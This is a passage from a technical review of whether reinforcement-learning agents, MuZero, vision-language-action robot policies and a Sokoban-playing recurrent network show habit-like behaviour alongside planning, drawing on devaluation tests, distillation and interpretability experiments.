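Han and colleagues then cut the left exit's reward to zero and replaced the goal image with the view from the right exit. They tested groups of 50 agents trained for 40,000, 80,000, 160,000 or 320,000 steps, and compared the last two trials before the change with the first two after it. Agents trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps switched to the right exit in significant numbers, while those trained for 160,000 or 320,000 steps switched much less. Some agents headed for the left exit, then turned round.

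This test closely resembles the one psychologists give rats, and the overtrained agents' behaviour comes close to a habit in the strict sense. They had been reinforced for going left in this maze and kept doing so when the left exit was worth nothing. Unlike the rats, though, the agents still received feedback during the test and could learn that the left exit was no longer rewarded, although two trials gave them little time to do so. The habit part was also built to be insensitive to the new goal image, which only the planning part receives. The experiment shows that training can give such a habit part enough influence to override a planner that has the new goal.

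It is less clear how the habit comes to control behaviour. It may outweigh the planner in the average, draw the search towards itself through D, or end the search too soon. The agents acted on the combined intention throughout this experiment. Running the overtrained agents on the goal-directed intention alone, with and without D and with the full 16 rounds of search, would separate these explanations. However, removing the habit may just give the slower process time to finish, as Balleine and Dezfouli warn about lesions.

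The agents' later relearning shows how much the two parts influence each other. Agents with longer initial training took longer to adapt to the new rewards, even though they relied more on the planner and their habitual intention became less certain than that of agents with less training. The planner was itself slow to adapt, and Han and colleagues suggest that D may have kept it close to the old habit.

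In a second experiment, the agents trained with equal rewards at both exits. The researchers then froze the networks and removed the habit's direct influence, so the agents acted on the goal-directed intention alone. The agents usually achieved their new goals, which included reaching a place in the middle of the maze and seeing as much red, or as little blue, as possible. An earlier design with a fixed prior, described in *Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023), succeeded in 97.4% to 100% of trials, depending on the goal. The colour goals were fairly easy because they only required choosing the correct one of two exits.

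Either the habitual or the goal-directed intention can drive the robot alone, but both need the same policy network, so damage to that network would impair both kinds of behaviour. The planner also shares the habit's limits and may be unable to reach places that the agent's habitual behaviour never covers. Jun Tani, one of the researchers, defends this restriction in *Simplicity versus adaptability*, an account from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, arguing that considering every possible action would be too demanding.

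### Copying a planner into a fast policy

*Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mathematics to replace a planner altogether. Its system, Habi, learns from a diffusion planner, which refines random noise step by step into a sequence of future states. Such planners perform well but can take a large fraction of a second, or longer, to choose one action.

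Habi has four small networks. The prior encoder computes an intention from the current state, and the posterior encoder computes one from the state and the action the planner chose. A shared decoder turns an intention into an action. The critic learns from the planner's value function to estimate how good an action is. Training penalises the decoder's errors in reproducing the planner's action from the posterior intention, as well as the divergence between the two intentions. The system adjusts the weight on the divergence as it trains, because too little weight leaves the habit poorly aligned with the planner and too much makes the decoder inaccurate.

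After training, Habi runs without the planner and the posterior encoder. It draws five intentions from the prior encoder, decodes each into an action, and takes the one the critic rates highest. Lu and colleagues measured speed on a laptop processor:

| Tasks | Teacher | Teacher's decisions per second | Habi's decisions per second | Teacher's score | Habi's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm in a kitchen | Diffusion planner | 2.7 | 386 | 83.8 | 82.3 |
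| Two-dimensional mazes | Diffusion planner | 2.8 | 1,533 | 163.6 | 164.5 |
| Simulated running and hopping | Diffusion policy | 197 | 1,330 | 90.5 | 89.2 |
| Four-legged robot in mazes | Diffusion policy | 199 | 908 | 80.5 | 80.3 |

In the kitchen and the two-dimensional mazes, Habi is roughly 140 and 550 times faster than the planner, with almost the same score. On a server's graphics processor running ten environments at once, it is about 19 and 47 times faster. The other two rows are weaker evidence about turning planning into habit, because Habi's teacher there is a diffusion policy, which is slower than Habi but also generates the next action directly, without a plan.

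The critic affects the sense in which Habi is a "habit". Habi uses it to compare actions by their stored values, as a model-free learner does. Without the critic, Habi just produces an action like the planner's, which is closer to the value-free habits that Miller and colleagues describe. Removing the critic lowered the average score only from 82.3 to 80.4 in the kitchen and from 164.5 to 161.3 in the two-dimensional mazes, but in one of the four-legged robot's mazes the score fell from 65.2 to 3.8.

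Lu and colleagues report no devaluation test, so the fast policy is at most habit-like. It would presumably fail one, since it receives no signal that a reward has changed. But the planner might fail too, because it chooses among candidate plans using values learned from a fixed set of records. A fair test would update the planner's values, confirm that it chooses differently, and then check whether the fast policy, which copies the planner, still behaves as before.

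After training, deleting either the planner or the fast policy leaves the other unchanged. But the policy learned to copy the planner's actions, so if the planner had learned to pursue something undesirable, the policy could keep producing the same actions after the planner was deleted.

### MuZero without its search

MuZero, which did better than a model-free method but worse than an ideal planner in van Seijen's tests, keeps its learned policy and its search running together. Chess programs such as Leela also pair a network with a search. MuZero turns its observations into an internal state and predicts how each action would change that state and what reward would follow. It also predicts a value for the state and a policy, which gives each action a probability. The search uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions, at each point following the action with the highest

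Q + c·π·√N/(1 + n)

Q is the action's estimated value so far, π is the probability the policy gives it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of times the search has tried any action at that point, and c sets the strength of the second term. The agent then favours the actions that the search tried most often.

Training teaches the policy to predict how often the search will try each action. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), trains its model, policy and value together to match the search's improved estimates and the observed rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this creates a loop in which search provides better training targets and training improves later searches.

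Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, removed the search from different points in this loop. They tested agents on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Go on a small board, and scored them on a scale where random behaviour was 0% and full MuZero was 100%. An agent that looked only one step ahead during training, and acted without search, reached a median of 46.7%. Using the full search only to teach the policy raised this to 68.5%, and using it only to choose actions during training gave 66.7%. Using it for both raised the median to 90.3%, even though the agent had no search during testing.

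Removing the search after training thus lowered the score by about a tenth, while removing it from training as well lowered the score by more than half. By the end of training, the policy already contained most of what the search contributed. The main exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, where the agents still needed to search as they acted.

When Hamrick and colleagues increased the search to 625 simulations per decision, the median score fell by 4.7 percentage points, possibly because errors in the learned model add up over long imagined sequences. Performance collapsed when they used a search that expands every action in turn and ignores the policy, even when they replaced the learned model with the real game. They suspect that MuZero's value estimates are unreliable for actions the policy rarely takes.

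More recently, *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar weakness in the learned model. On three simpler tasks, the model predicted rewards less accurately for sequences of actions that the agent was unlikely to take. The researchers then gave every action the same prior probability, so that the policy no longer guided the search. To isolate the model's contribution, they also replaced the learned values with imagined play. The search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In the third task, balancing a pole on a cart, it partly worked but did much worse than the same search with the real rules.

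He et al. found that search substantially improved their agents' choices throughout training when all its parts were in place, so how much search helps depends on the task and perhaps on how far training has gone. MuZero shows only half of a double dissociation, because its policy often works well without the search, but the search may not work without the policy.

Under this formula, the policy could make even an explicit planner look habitual. Suppose the policy gives the usual action a probability of 99% and an alternative 1%, and the search currently estimates the same value for both. Ignoring any random exploration, the search tries the usual action about 99 times before it tries the alternative once. Hamrick and colleagues used 50 simulations per decision for most tasks, so a search of that size would never consider the alternative. The search would try the alternative sooner if the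 model already predicted a lower value for the usual action, as it should after a successful devaluation. If MuZero persists with a devalued action, researchers would therefore need to check whether the search tried anything else. Making all the actions equally likely would force the search to try others, but it would also push the search into sequences for which the model is least reliable, so a bad choice afterwards would not show that the original behaviour was a habit.

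## Robot policies with separate parts for reasoning and movement

MuZero's search and policy depend on each other even though they are separate parts of its design. The same issue arises with robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Many of them run a vision-language-action policy, a network that receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and outputs movements. Designers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from internet data to interpret pictures and text. Many then add a smaller motor network, called an action expert, and train the system on recorded demonstrations. These two parts may also depend on each other, so we can't assume from the design alone that the vision-language model is the planner and the motor network is the habit system.

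### From an instruction to a movement

*GR00T N1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on its policy for humanoid robots, calls the policy's vision-language model "System 2" and its motor network "System 1", after the slow and fast systems in a theory of human thinking. The vision-language model runs 10 times a second, while the motor network generates movements at 120 steps a second.

The vision-language model converts each camera image into 64 lists of numbers and processes them with the words of the instruction. It then sends the motor network the activations of its 12th layer, which contain information about both the images and the text, rather than a written plan or a named target. The motor network combines these activations with the current state of the robot's body and outputs the next 16 actions together.

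The network generates actions by flow matching, which turns random numbers into a movement. During training, it receives a demonstrated action mixed with noise and learns to predict the action minus the noise. When the robot acts, the network starts from random numbers and takes four steps, each time adding a quarter of its prediction to the current numbers. If one random number is 0.2 and the right command is 1.0, a perfect network predicts 0.8 at each step, and the number rises to 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and finally 1.0. The procedure does not compare the consequences of different movements, so it is not planning.

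*OpenHelix*, a survey by Cui, Ding and colleagues (2025), describes other designs, including some that pass the activity of one special token between the parts and others that pass a condensed summary of the image and text. It also argues that GR00T N1 isn't strictly a dual system, because its motor network has no camera input of its own. Whether the motor network has its own camera input affects where a habit could form. A network that has it could recognise a familiar scene and start a familiar movement, whatever the slower part sends. GR00T N1's motor network could recognise the scene only from what the vision-language model passes on.

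### Trained movements in changed tasks

Much of the evidence that robots persist with trained movements comes from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm handles household objects. Its four main suites, Goal, Object, Spatial and Long, contain ten tasks each. The standard test repeats the training tasks with barely visible changes to the objects' starting positions.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested larger changes in *LIBERO-PRO*. In one trained task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood, and when they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm moved almost as before. Policies that succeeded in over 90% of standard trials almost never succeeded when the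 researchers moved objects or changed the task. The main exception was π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, which still succeeded in 38% of trials on the Goal suite when the researchers moved objects.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked robots for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task.

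This resembles outcome devaluation. The robot's weights are frozen, the new instruction makes the soup irrelevant, and the robot fetches the soup anyway. But a rat in a devaluation test only has to stop pressing, whereas this robot also has to perform a task it never practised in that scene. It may fail because it can't do the new task, rather than because the old movement overrides a new goal. The other changes are further from devaluation. Random letters don't indicate that the old goal has lost its value. Moving the bottle doesn't change the goal's value but makes the usual movement useless, so it is closer to the test in which pressing a lever no longer brings a drink.

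In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) came closer to telling a policy that an outcome is unwanted by putting "do not" in front of the instruction. π0.5 completed the forbidden task in 29 of 30 trials, but it may simply not have understood the negation. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of robot training data in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique, and such data does little to teach a policy what small changes in wording mean. These behaviours are therefore habit-like at most.

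Whether a robot follows its instruction also depends on whether it needed to during training. Each scene in the Object suite goes with one task, so a policy can learn what to do from the picture alone. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a test that replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". A modified version of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, succeeded in 96.2% of trials on the Object suite and 5.4% on the Goal suite. The same kind of policy can therefore look habitual in some scenes even though it depends heavily on its instruction in others.

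Newer policies perform better in altered scenes. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists π0.5 at 84.6% on LIBERO-Plus and the older OpenVLA-OFT at 71.4%. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the policy ABot-M0 scores 80.0% overall and 83.9% on reworded instructions, without extra training. The score for reworded instructions is weak evidence about habits, because the task stays the same and a policy that ignores language can pass. *APT* (2026) uses two tests from LIBERO-PRO that a policy fails if it repeats its trained movement. One swaps the objects' positions, and the other names a different object in the same scene.

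### Changing a robot's written reasoning

Some policies generate written reasoning before the robot moves, and researchers can edit this text. DeepThinkVLA, for example, generates a short passage before each group of ten actions. For the task "turn on the stove", the passage describes where the stove and its knob are, then gives an instruction to turn the knob.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested whether the robot's movements depend on this text. A program replaced each object name in the passage with another from a fixed list, so "stove" might become "cream cheese box" throughout. The rest of the wording, the instruction, the network's weights and the objects' starting positions stayed the same. The program repeated the swap each time the policy wrote a new passage.

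The team also ran the experiment in reverse, corrupting the instruction but supplying the passage the policy would have written for the correct instruction. The table gives the results for the ten Goal tasks, with 600 trials per row.

| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | The policy's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
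| Object names swapped | Written for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Corrupting the reasoning alone lowered performance by 20.8 percentage points. In an earlier run that covered all four suites, the same change lowered performance by 19.3 points on Goal, 6.2 on Spatial, 4.7 on Long and 3.2 on Object. Trinh and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each suite depends on language. On the Goal suite, the picture is compatible with all ten tasks, so the robot can identify the right one only from text. On the Object and Long suites, the task is largely clear from the scene. Every Spatial task is to put a bowl on a plate, and the text is needed only to specify which of two identical bowls to use. The explanation fits the pattern, but the team did not test it separately. They dropped a planned check across all forty tasks because their measure hardly varied within most suites.

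Even on the Goal suite, the robot usually succeeded with corrupted reasoning. It still had the correct instruction, and most of the substitute names referred to objects not in the scene. The researchers looked closely at five trials of the stove task. The robot turned on the stove in the three trials where the text named an object that wasn't there. In the other two, the text named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for that instead.

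When the instruction was wrong, correct reasoning raised success on all ten tasks, by between 10 points (putting a wine bottle on a rack) and 87 points (turning on the stove). The team had predicted that success would be within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it was 38 points below normal. The written reasoning influences the movement, but the instruction probably also affects it directly.

The study tested one policy in simulation, and its ten tasks are enough to detect only large effects. Trinh and colleagues counted success only on the original task, so the 20.8 points include both cases where the robot pursued the wrong object and other failures. Their method of inserting text also duplicated the markers around it, and they checked the effect of this duplication on only one action. Supplying correct reasoning both removes a misleading passage and adds a helpful one. A trial with an empty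 passage would separate the two effects.

The result may not carry over to other policies either. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier study that paired reasoning with mismatched instructions. In that study, a policy called GraspVLA did the task described in its reasoning 94% of the time and never did the instructed one. DeepThinkVLA's text can redirect the robot, but it mostly names a target and the next motion without comparing possible actions, so its influence is not evidence of planning.

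### Looking for the target and the movement inside the network

To look for the trained movement itself, Grant and colleagues recorded the activity of π0.5's motor network during one task and copied it into the same network at every step of another, while the robot's cameras showed the second scene. In 99.6% of cases where the two tasks' movements could be told apart, the arm's movement was closer to that of the first task than the second. Copying in random activity of the same strength had this result about half the time, as expected by chance. The effect was much weaker in two other policies, at 57.0% in GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% in SmolVLA.

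On a real arm, the copied activity produced the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials for one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 with the tasks reversed. The researchers then moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, even if that meant grasping nothing.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the motor network holds movements tied to fixed places in the workspace. That may be right, but the experiment does not show that the movements are habits. The copied activity came from the end of the motor network, where even a system that plans carefully would already have chosen a movement. Replaying it should send the arm to the old place whether the movement was habitual or planned. Without the copied activity, the real robot went to the object's new position.

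They also propose that the vision-language model selects the goal and the motor network carries it out. In SmolVLA, copying activity into the motor network sent the arm to the wrong place, while copying it into the vision-language model tended to make the robot stall. Stalling is weak evidence about goals, since many kinds of damage could cause it. Better evidence comes from policies run without an instruction. In four of five policies, the robot chose the right task when activity was edited in the place the instruction normally occupies, but not when the edits were random.

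*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) traces where the instruction affects the motor network. In GR00T N1.7, a successor to GR00T N1, the motor network uses the text only at every fourth layer, and changing the instruction mostly affected the early layers. In π0.5, the effects were spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. Both policies reacted strongly when "left" was changed to "right", but fairly little when the instruction named an object that was not there. The tests used recorded demonstrations, so they show that wording affects the output, but not that the robot would follow the new instruction correctly.

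Their results also show that a common shortcut for activation patching can be unreliable. Patching is slow, so researchers often estimate its results from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. These estimates correlated strongly with real patching in GR00T N1.7 (0.95) but hardly at all in π0.5 (0.09).

### Testing what crosses the boundary

Neither a diagram that puts a reasoning part above a movement part nor success on the whole task shows which part does what. NVIDIA trained both parts of GR00T N1 together, and nothing in that training forces one part to choose the target and the other to choose the movement. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 105 papers on robots and other agents that use language, warns that a readable intermediate step may have no effect on what the agent does.

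A more direct test changes only what passes from one part to the other. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) does this with π0.5 and two other policies, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. Suppose there is an apple on the left and a banana on the right, and the instruction asks for the apple. The researchers replace the signals from the vision-language model with signals from another run. They keep the motor network, the robot's state and the random starting numbers the same. The arm should then move differently depending on what the signals carry:

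| Source of the replacement signals | If they carry the object's identity | If they carry the scene's layout | If they carry the target's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scene, banana requested | Right | Left | Right |
| Fruits swapped, apple requested | Left | Right | Right |
| Fruits swapped, banana requested | Right | Right | Left |

The results matched the last column. When the requested object changed but its location did not, the replacement moved the arm's planned path at most 2.2% of the way towards the other object. When the location changed, replacing the signals at just three neighbouring layers moved the path about 70% of the way in MolmoBot and π0.5, and over 40% in MolmoAct2.

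The signals might still have carried both the identity and the layout, with the motor network combining them. To test this, the researchers replaced only the activity belonging to the image, the object's name or the text. With the target in the same place, none of these changes moved the path by more than 5%, so the vision-language model had apparently already computed where to reach.

The researchers then trained a version of MolmoBot that kept only three of the 36 connections between its parts. It succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated trials, almost the same as the original's 46.9%. The patching tests covered only the first moment of each task, with 13 pairs of objects in two positions. The signals may also specify part of the movement as well as a location, in which case the vision-language model does some of the processing attributed to the motor network.

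Locating a habit would require combining the interface test with devaluation, which none of these studies did. Researchers could train a policy on two goals in one scene, one far more often than the other, and confirm that it can pursue either on request. They would then tell it, in words it has been shown to understand, that the frequent goal is no longer wanted. If the arm still went to the old target, they could check what the vision-language model was sending. If that signal still pointed to the old target, the fault would be in the supposed reasoning part. If it pointed to the new target, the habit would more likely be in the motor network.

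## A Sokoban network that learned to plan

Unlike the robots in the previous section, whose designers separated reasoning from movement, the network that Bush and colleagues examined has no such boundary. It learned to plan in the puzzle game Sokoban through trial and error, without being given a planner or a model of the game. Researchers have since traced much of the planning to particular weights, which makes the network a good place to check whether a habit-like process exists alongside the planner.

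In Sokoban, an agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. It pushes a box by walking into it, but it can't pull one or push two at once. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 for finishing, and it loses a little with every move.

The network has three layers, each with 32 channels. A channel holds one number for every square of the board, so the network's activity has the same layout as the puzzle. Each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, for a total of nine layers of computation. Researchers call each run a tick. The network also carries its activity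 over from one move to the next.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced this design in 2019 as the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million moves with an actor-critic method, the same type of model-free training that Wang and colleagues used for the two-step task. The trained network solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on.

Guez and colleagues had already noticed that such agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps first, as if they were using the time to think. But the two-step task showed how easily learned rules can be mistaken for planning, so Bush and colleagues looked inside the network.

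### An arrow on every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network stores its plan square by square. For each square, they looked for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible labels are up, down, left, right and never. The correct label depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it play each level to the end and then labelled the squares.

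They then trained probes to read these answers from the activity at a single square. Each probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to work out a route by itself. It might still do well by using cues in the picture, since a box next to a target will probably end up on that target. The researchers therefore trained the same probes on the raw picture as a baseline.

They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. Plain accuracy would make the probes look better than they are, because "never" is correct for most squares. For box pushes, the probes on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 in the four directions. The raw-picture probes scored 0 in three directions and 0.31 in the fourth. That baseline is very weak, since a single square of the picture reveals almost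 nothing. When both kinds of probe were also given the eight surrounding squares, the raw-picture probes rose to about 0.41 and the network probes to between 0.93 and 0.94.

The comparison is still a little uneven because the activity at one square already contains information from elsewhere on the board, whereas one square of the picture does not. An untrained network with the same architecture would be a stricter baseline.

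The same method suggests that the network's plan is more like a map of arrows than a list of its next moves. Probes predicting the agent's action up to ten steps ahead did only slightly better on the network's activity than on the raw picture, even though they had access to a whole layer at once.

### Fifteen extra ticks

If the network builds its plan step by step, the plan should improve with time. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the arrows that the probes read predicted what the agent later did with steadily increasing accuracy. In individual levels, the researchers saw routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time.

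A set of hand-built levels tested this more sharply. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns a point but seals the corridor, so the agent has to push it aside. With a corridor of 2 squares, the agent solved at least half the levels without any extra time. With the longest corridor, 14 squares, it needed to stand still for three steps to do as well. These results look like the product of a route that grows backwards from the far end, since it would take longer to reach the mouth of a longer corridor. A rule such as "don't block corridors" should work equally fast at any length.

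Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design for longer, about two billion moves. Standing still for six steps raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved from 76.6% to 81.3%. In the levels it solved only with this extra time, it placed its first box about four steps too early when it didn't wait.

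### Forcing the long way round

Being able to read the arrows doesn't show that the agent uses them. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In one set of levels the agent had to walk to the boxes, and in the other it had to push a box to a target. Without intervention, the agent took the short route.

The researchers then edited the network's activity while it played. A trained probe contains one vector for each answer, and adding the "left" vector to the activity at a square strengthens the probe's "left" output there. They added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route and a direction vector to the square where the long route begins. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting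 25 designs.

| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because the agent had only two routes available, so anything that disrupted the short one could send it down the other. For the agent's route, their success rate also varied widely, with a standard deviation across the five sets of random vectors of more than 30 percentage points in every layer. The clearest result in the table is therefore for boxes at layer 3, where the probe vectors succeeded in 80.6% of trials and the random ones in 4.1%.

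The 98.8% for the agent's route doesn't hold in ordinary play. On difficult standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the arrow on a single square and checked whether the next move changed to match. Edits to box arrows worked in 49.3% of cases and edits to agent arrows in only 7.1%. The tests differ in several ways, but a likely reason for the drop is that in a real level the agent walks mostly to carry out its plan for the boxes, so it is unlikely to change its route while that plan stays the same.

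An arrow could also be a decision that the network made without evaluating its consequences. To test this, Bush and colleagues added a wall partway through a level to block the planned route. In all five of their examples, the network replaced the blocked route with one that worked. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network switched to it in three of five examples and kept the longer route in the other two. The researchers suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching for alternatives. Five examples of each kind are too few to measure how often the network adapts, but they are relevant evidence because a stored response to the starting position would not change when a wall appears later.

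### How a route grows, stops and disappears

Probes show what information is present but not how the network produces it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 channels of the longer-trained network by hand and found that many can be read without a probe. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel at some square means that the agent is going to push a box right from there. They call these path channels. Some cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover 10 to 50 moves ahead, so the network can store two pushes from the same square that will happen in different directions at different times.

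The kernels that connect these channels do the planning. On a small example board, the box starts at b2, the target is at e4, and the arrows mark the route the network should find.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | | | | | |
| **2** | | box → | → | → | ↓ |
| **3** | | | wall | wall | ↓ |
| **4** | | | wall | | target |

The first kernels respond to the picture. They put arrows on the box's square, including "right" and "down", and on the squares from which a push would reach the target ("down" on e3 and "right" on d4).

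Extension kernels then lengthen these beginnings. A box that the agent pushes right from b2 lands on c2, so a forward kernel copies the "right" arrow to c2. On the target's side, the arrow on e3 is useful only if a box reaches e3, so a backward kernel copies "down" to e2. In the next round, the forward kernel copies "right" from c2 to d2. A turning kernel, working back from e2, also puts "right" on d2, because a box pushed right from d2 lands on e2. The two halves now meet, which completes the route. Turning kernels are weaker than straight ones, so routes tend to bend only where they have to.

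The arrow on d4 is useless because a box could only reach d4 through a wall. Walls produce negative numbers in the path channels, and the extension kernels spread those just as they spread positive ones. Suppose the arrow on d4 has a strength of 1, the wall at c4 has a value of −3, and the kernel adds half of the neighboring square's value. The arrow's strength becomes 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5, and the arrow disappears. The route that leads down from the box runs into the same wall and fades in the same way, starting at the end farthest from the box.

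Finally, arrows on the same square suppress each other. If "right" on b2 has reached 1.5 and "down" is at 0.6, and each subtracts half of the other, "right" falls to 1.2 and "down" to −0.15. Only one direction survives. (The strengths here are invented, and the real network spreads each operation over several channels and layers. On a 20-by-20 board its routes grew 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four moves.)

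These kernels contain part of a model of the game, which the network learned through model-free training. The forward kernel for "right" encodes that a push to the right moves a box one column over, and the negative numbers encode that boxes can't enter walls.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the account by altering the mechanisms it describes. When they zeroed the kernels through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, two equally good routes stayed active together. When they turned the negative numbers at a wall positive, the network's route went straight through the wall. They repeated this second test on cases from 512 levels in which an arrow had suddenly faded next to a negative square. Removing the negative number kept the arrow from fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-range channels and 48.9% for the short-range ones, where negative numbers also have other uses. The original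 network failed on zigzag mazes more than 15 squares wide because its arrows faded with distance, but multiplying the weights that update its memory by 1.2 let it solve mazes up to 25 squares wide.

The weakest part of the case for planning is evaluation. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported with low confidence that the network did not search in the sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value, partly because they could not find such a value in the network. The later work suggests that the strength of the arrows serves as a rough measure of that value. When the team gave the network two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one. Every move reduces the agent's reward, but the arrows don't encode the length of a route. The network usually chooses shorter routes because they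 connect first. It discards routes that cannot work, which is enough to meet the definition of planning used here, but it doesn't add up the reward each route would earn.

### Wiping the channels' memory

The hand inspection sorted the 96 channels into seven groups:

| Group | Channels | What they carry |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Future pushes in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Future steps in one direction |
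| Combined path | 29 | Future movements in several directions |
| Next action, local | 4 | The next move, marked at the agent's square |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | The next move, spread across the board |
| Entities | 8 | Mainly the targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups are the 59 path channels, and the other four are the 37 non-path channels. To test this division, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier moves and let the network recompute those channels without it. This disrupts the channels less than setting them to zero, because they still receive new information.

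Wiping the 59 path channels reduced the network's solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while wiping the 37 non-path channels reduced it by 10.5%. The larger drop could have come from wiping 22 more channels, so the researchers also wiped a random 37 of the path channels. This reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times the drop from wiping the same number of non-path channels, so the network depends far more, per channel, on the memory in its path channels.

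The comparison matches path and non-path channels only in number. The team describes the non-path channels as holding mostly short-term information that the network recomputes at each move, so wiping their memory should do little harm even if the network can't play without them. The experiment therefore shows where the plan is stored, but not that the network can do without the other channels.

It is also at most a single dissociation, because the only measure is the share of levels solved, and one group of channels matters more for it than the other. A double dissociation would need a second ability that gets worse when researchers disable the non-path channels but not when they wipe the path channels. Nobody has reported a double dissociation for this network, but levels that are one push away from completion might provide a test, if the right move is clear from the picture alone.

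### Looking for a habit

Most of the non-path channels serve the planner, although they would be the natural place for a habit system. The local next-action channels pick out the arrow at the agent's current position. The pooled ones spread that choice across the board, and the last part of the network converts it into a move. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited these channels, the agent's next move changed as intended in 98.9% and 99.7% of cases, compared with 86.3% for the box-movement channels. These channels strongly affect the next move, but they pass on whatever the plan contains, whereas a habit-like process would have to produce a response of its own. The entity channels map the board and determine where the planner starts and stops.

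The remaining 21 channels have no label. Of these, 11 are in the first layer, 8 in the second and 2 in the third. The researchers describe them as having no clear meaning and not being very useful. They also tried to predict each channel's activity, first from what was on the board alone and then with the agent's future moves included. Adding the future moves raised the average correlation for the unlabelled channels from 15.5% to 40.2%. Some of these channels therefore probably carry some weak information about the plan, in which case part of the 10.5% loss also came from damage to the planner.

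Three of the agent's behaviours look more like habits than any of its channels do. One is the hasty push at the mouth of the corridor, which is fast and learned, and ignores the box at the far end. However, Bush and colleagues corrected it on some levels by adding a single arrow at the mouth of the corridor, as if the route from the far end had already been planned up to that point. The same planner seems to produce both the bad push and the good one, depending on how far its planning has progressed.

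Another is what Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. They counted 13,702 such circles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five moves. The plan grew by about 2.0 squares per step during a circle and 1.4 at comparable moments outside one, so the agent gains planning time by circling. When the researchers let it stand still for six free steps, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. This is a little like devaluation, because the free steps removed most of the value of the extra time. A fixed habit of circling at the start of a level should have continued anyway. The network may still follow a simple learned rule, such as circling while the plan is incomplete.

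The best candidate for a habit-like process is the agent's tendency to avoid getting boxes stuck. When the researchers edited a box arrow so that the box would end up stuck against a wall, the agent tended to ignore the edit. This might be a learned reflex that overrides the plan, or it might equally be the planner detecting that the push leads nowhere. No experiment has separated the two explanations, so the behavior can be called habit-like at most.

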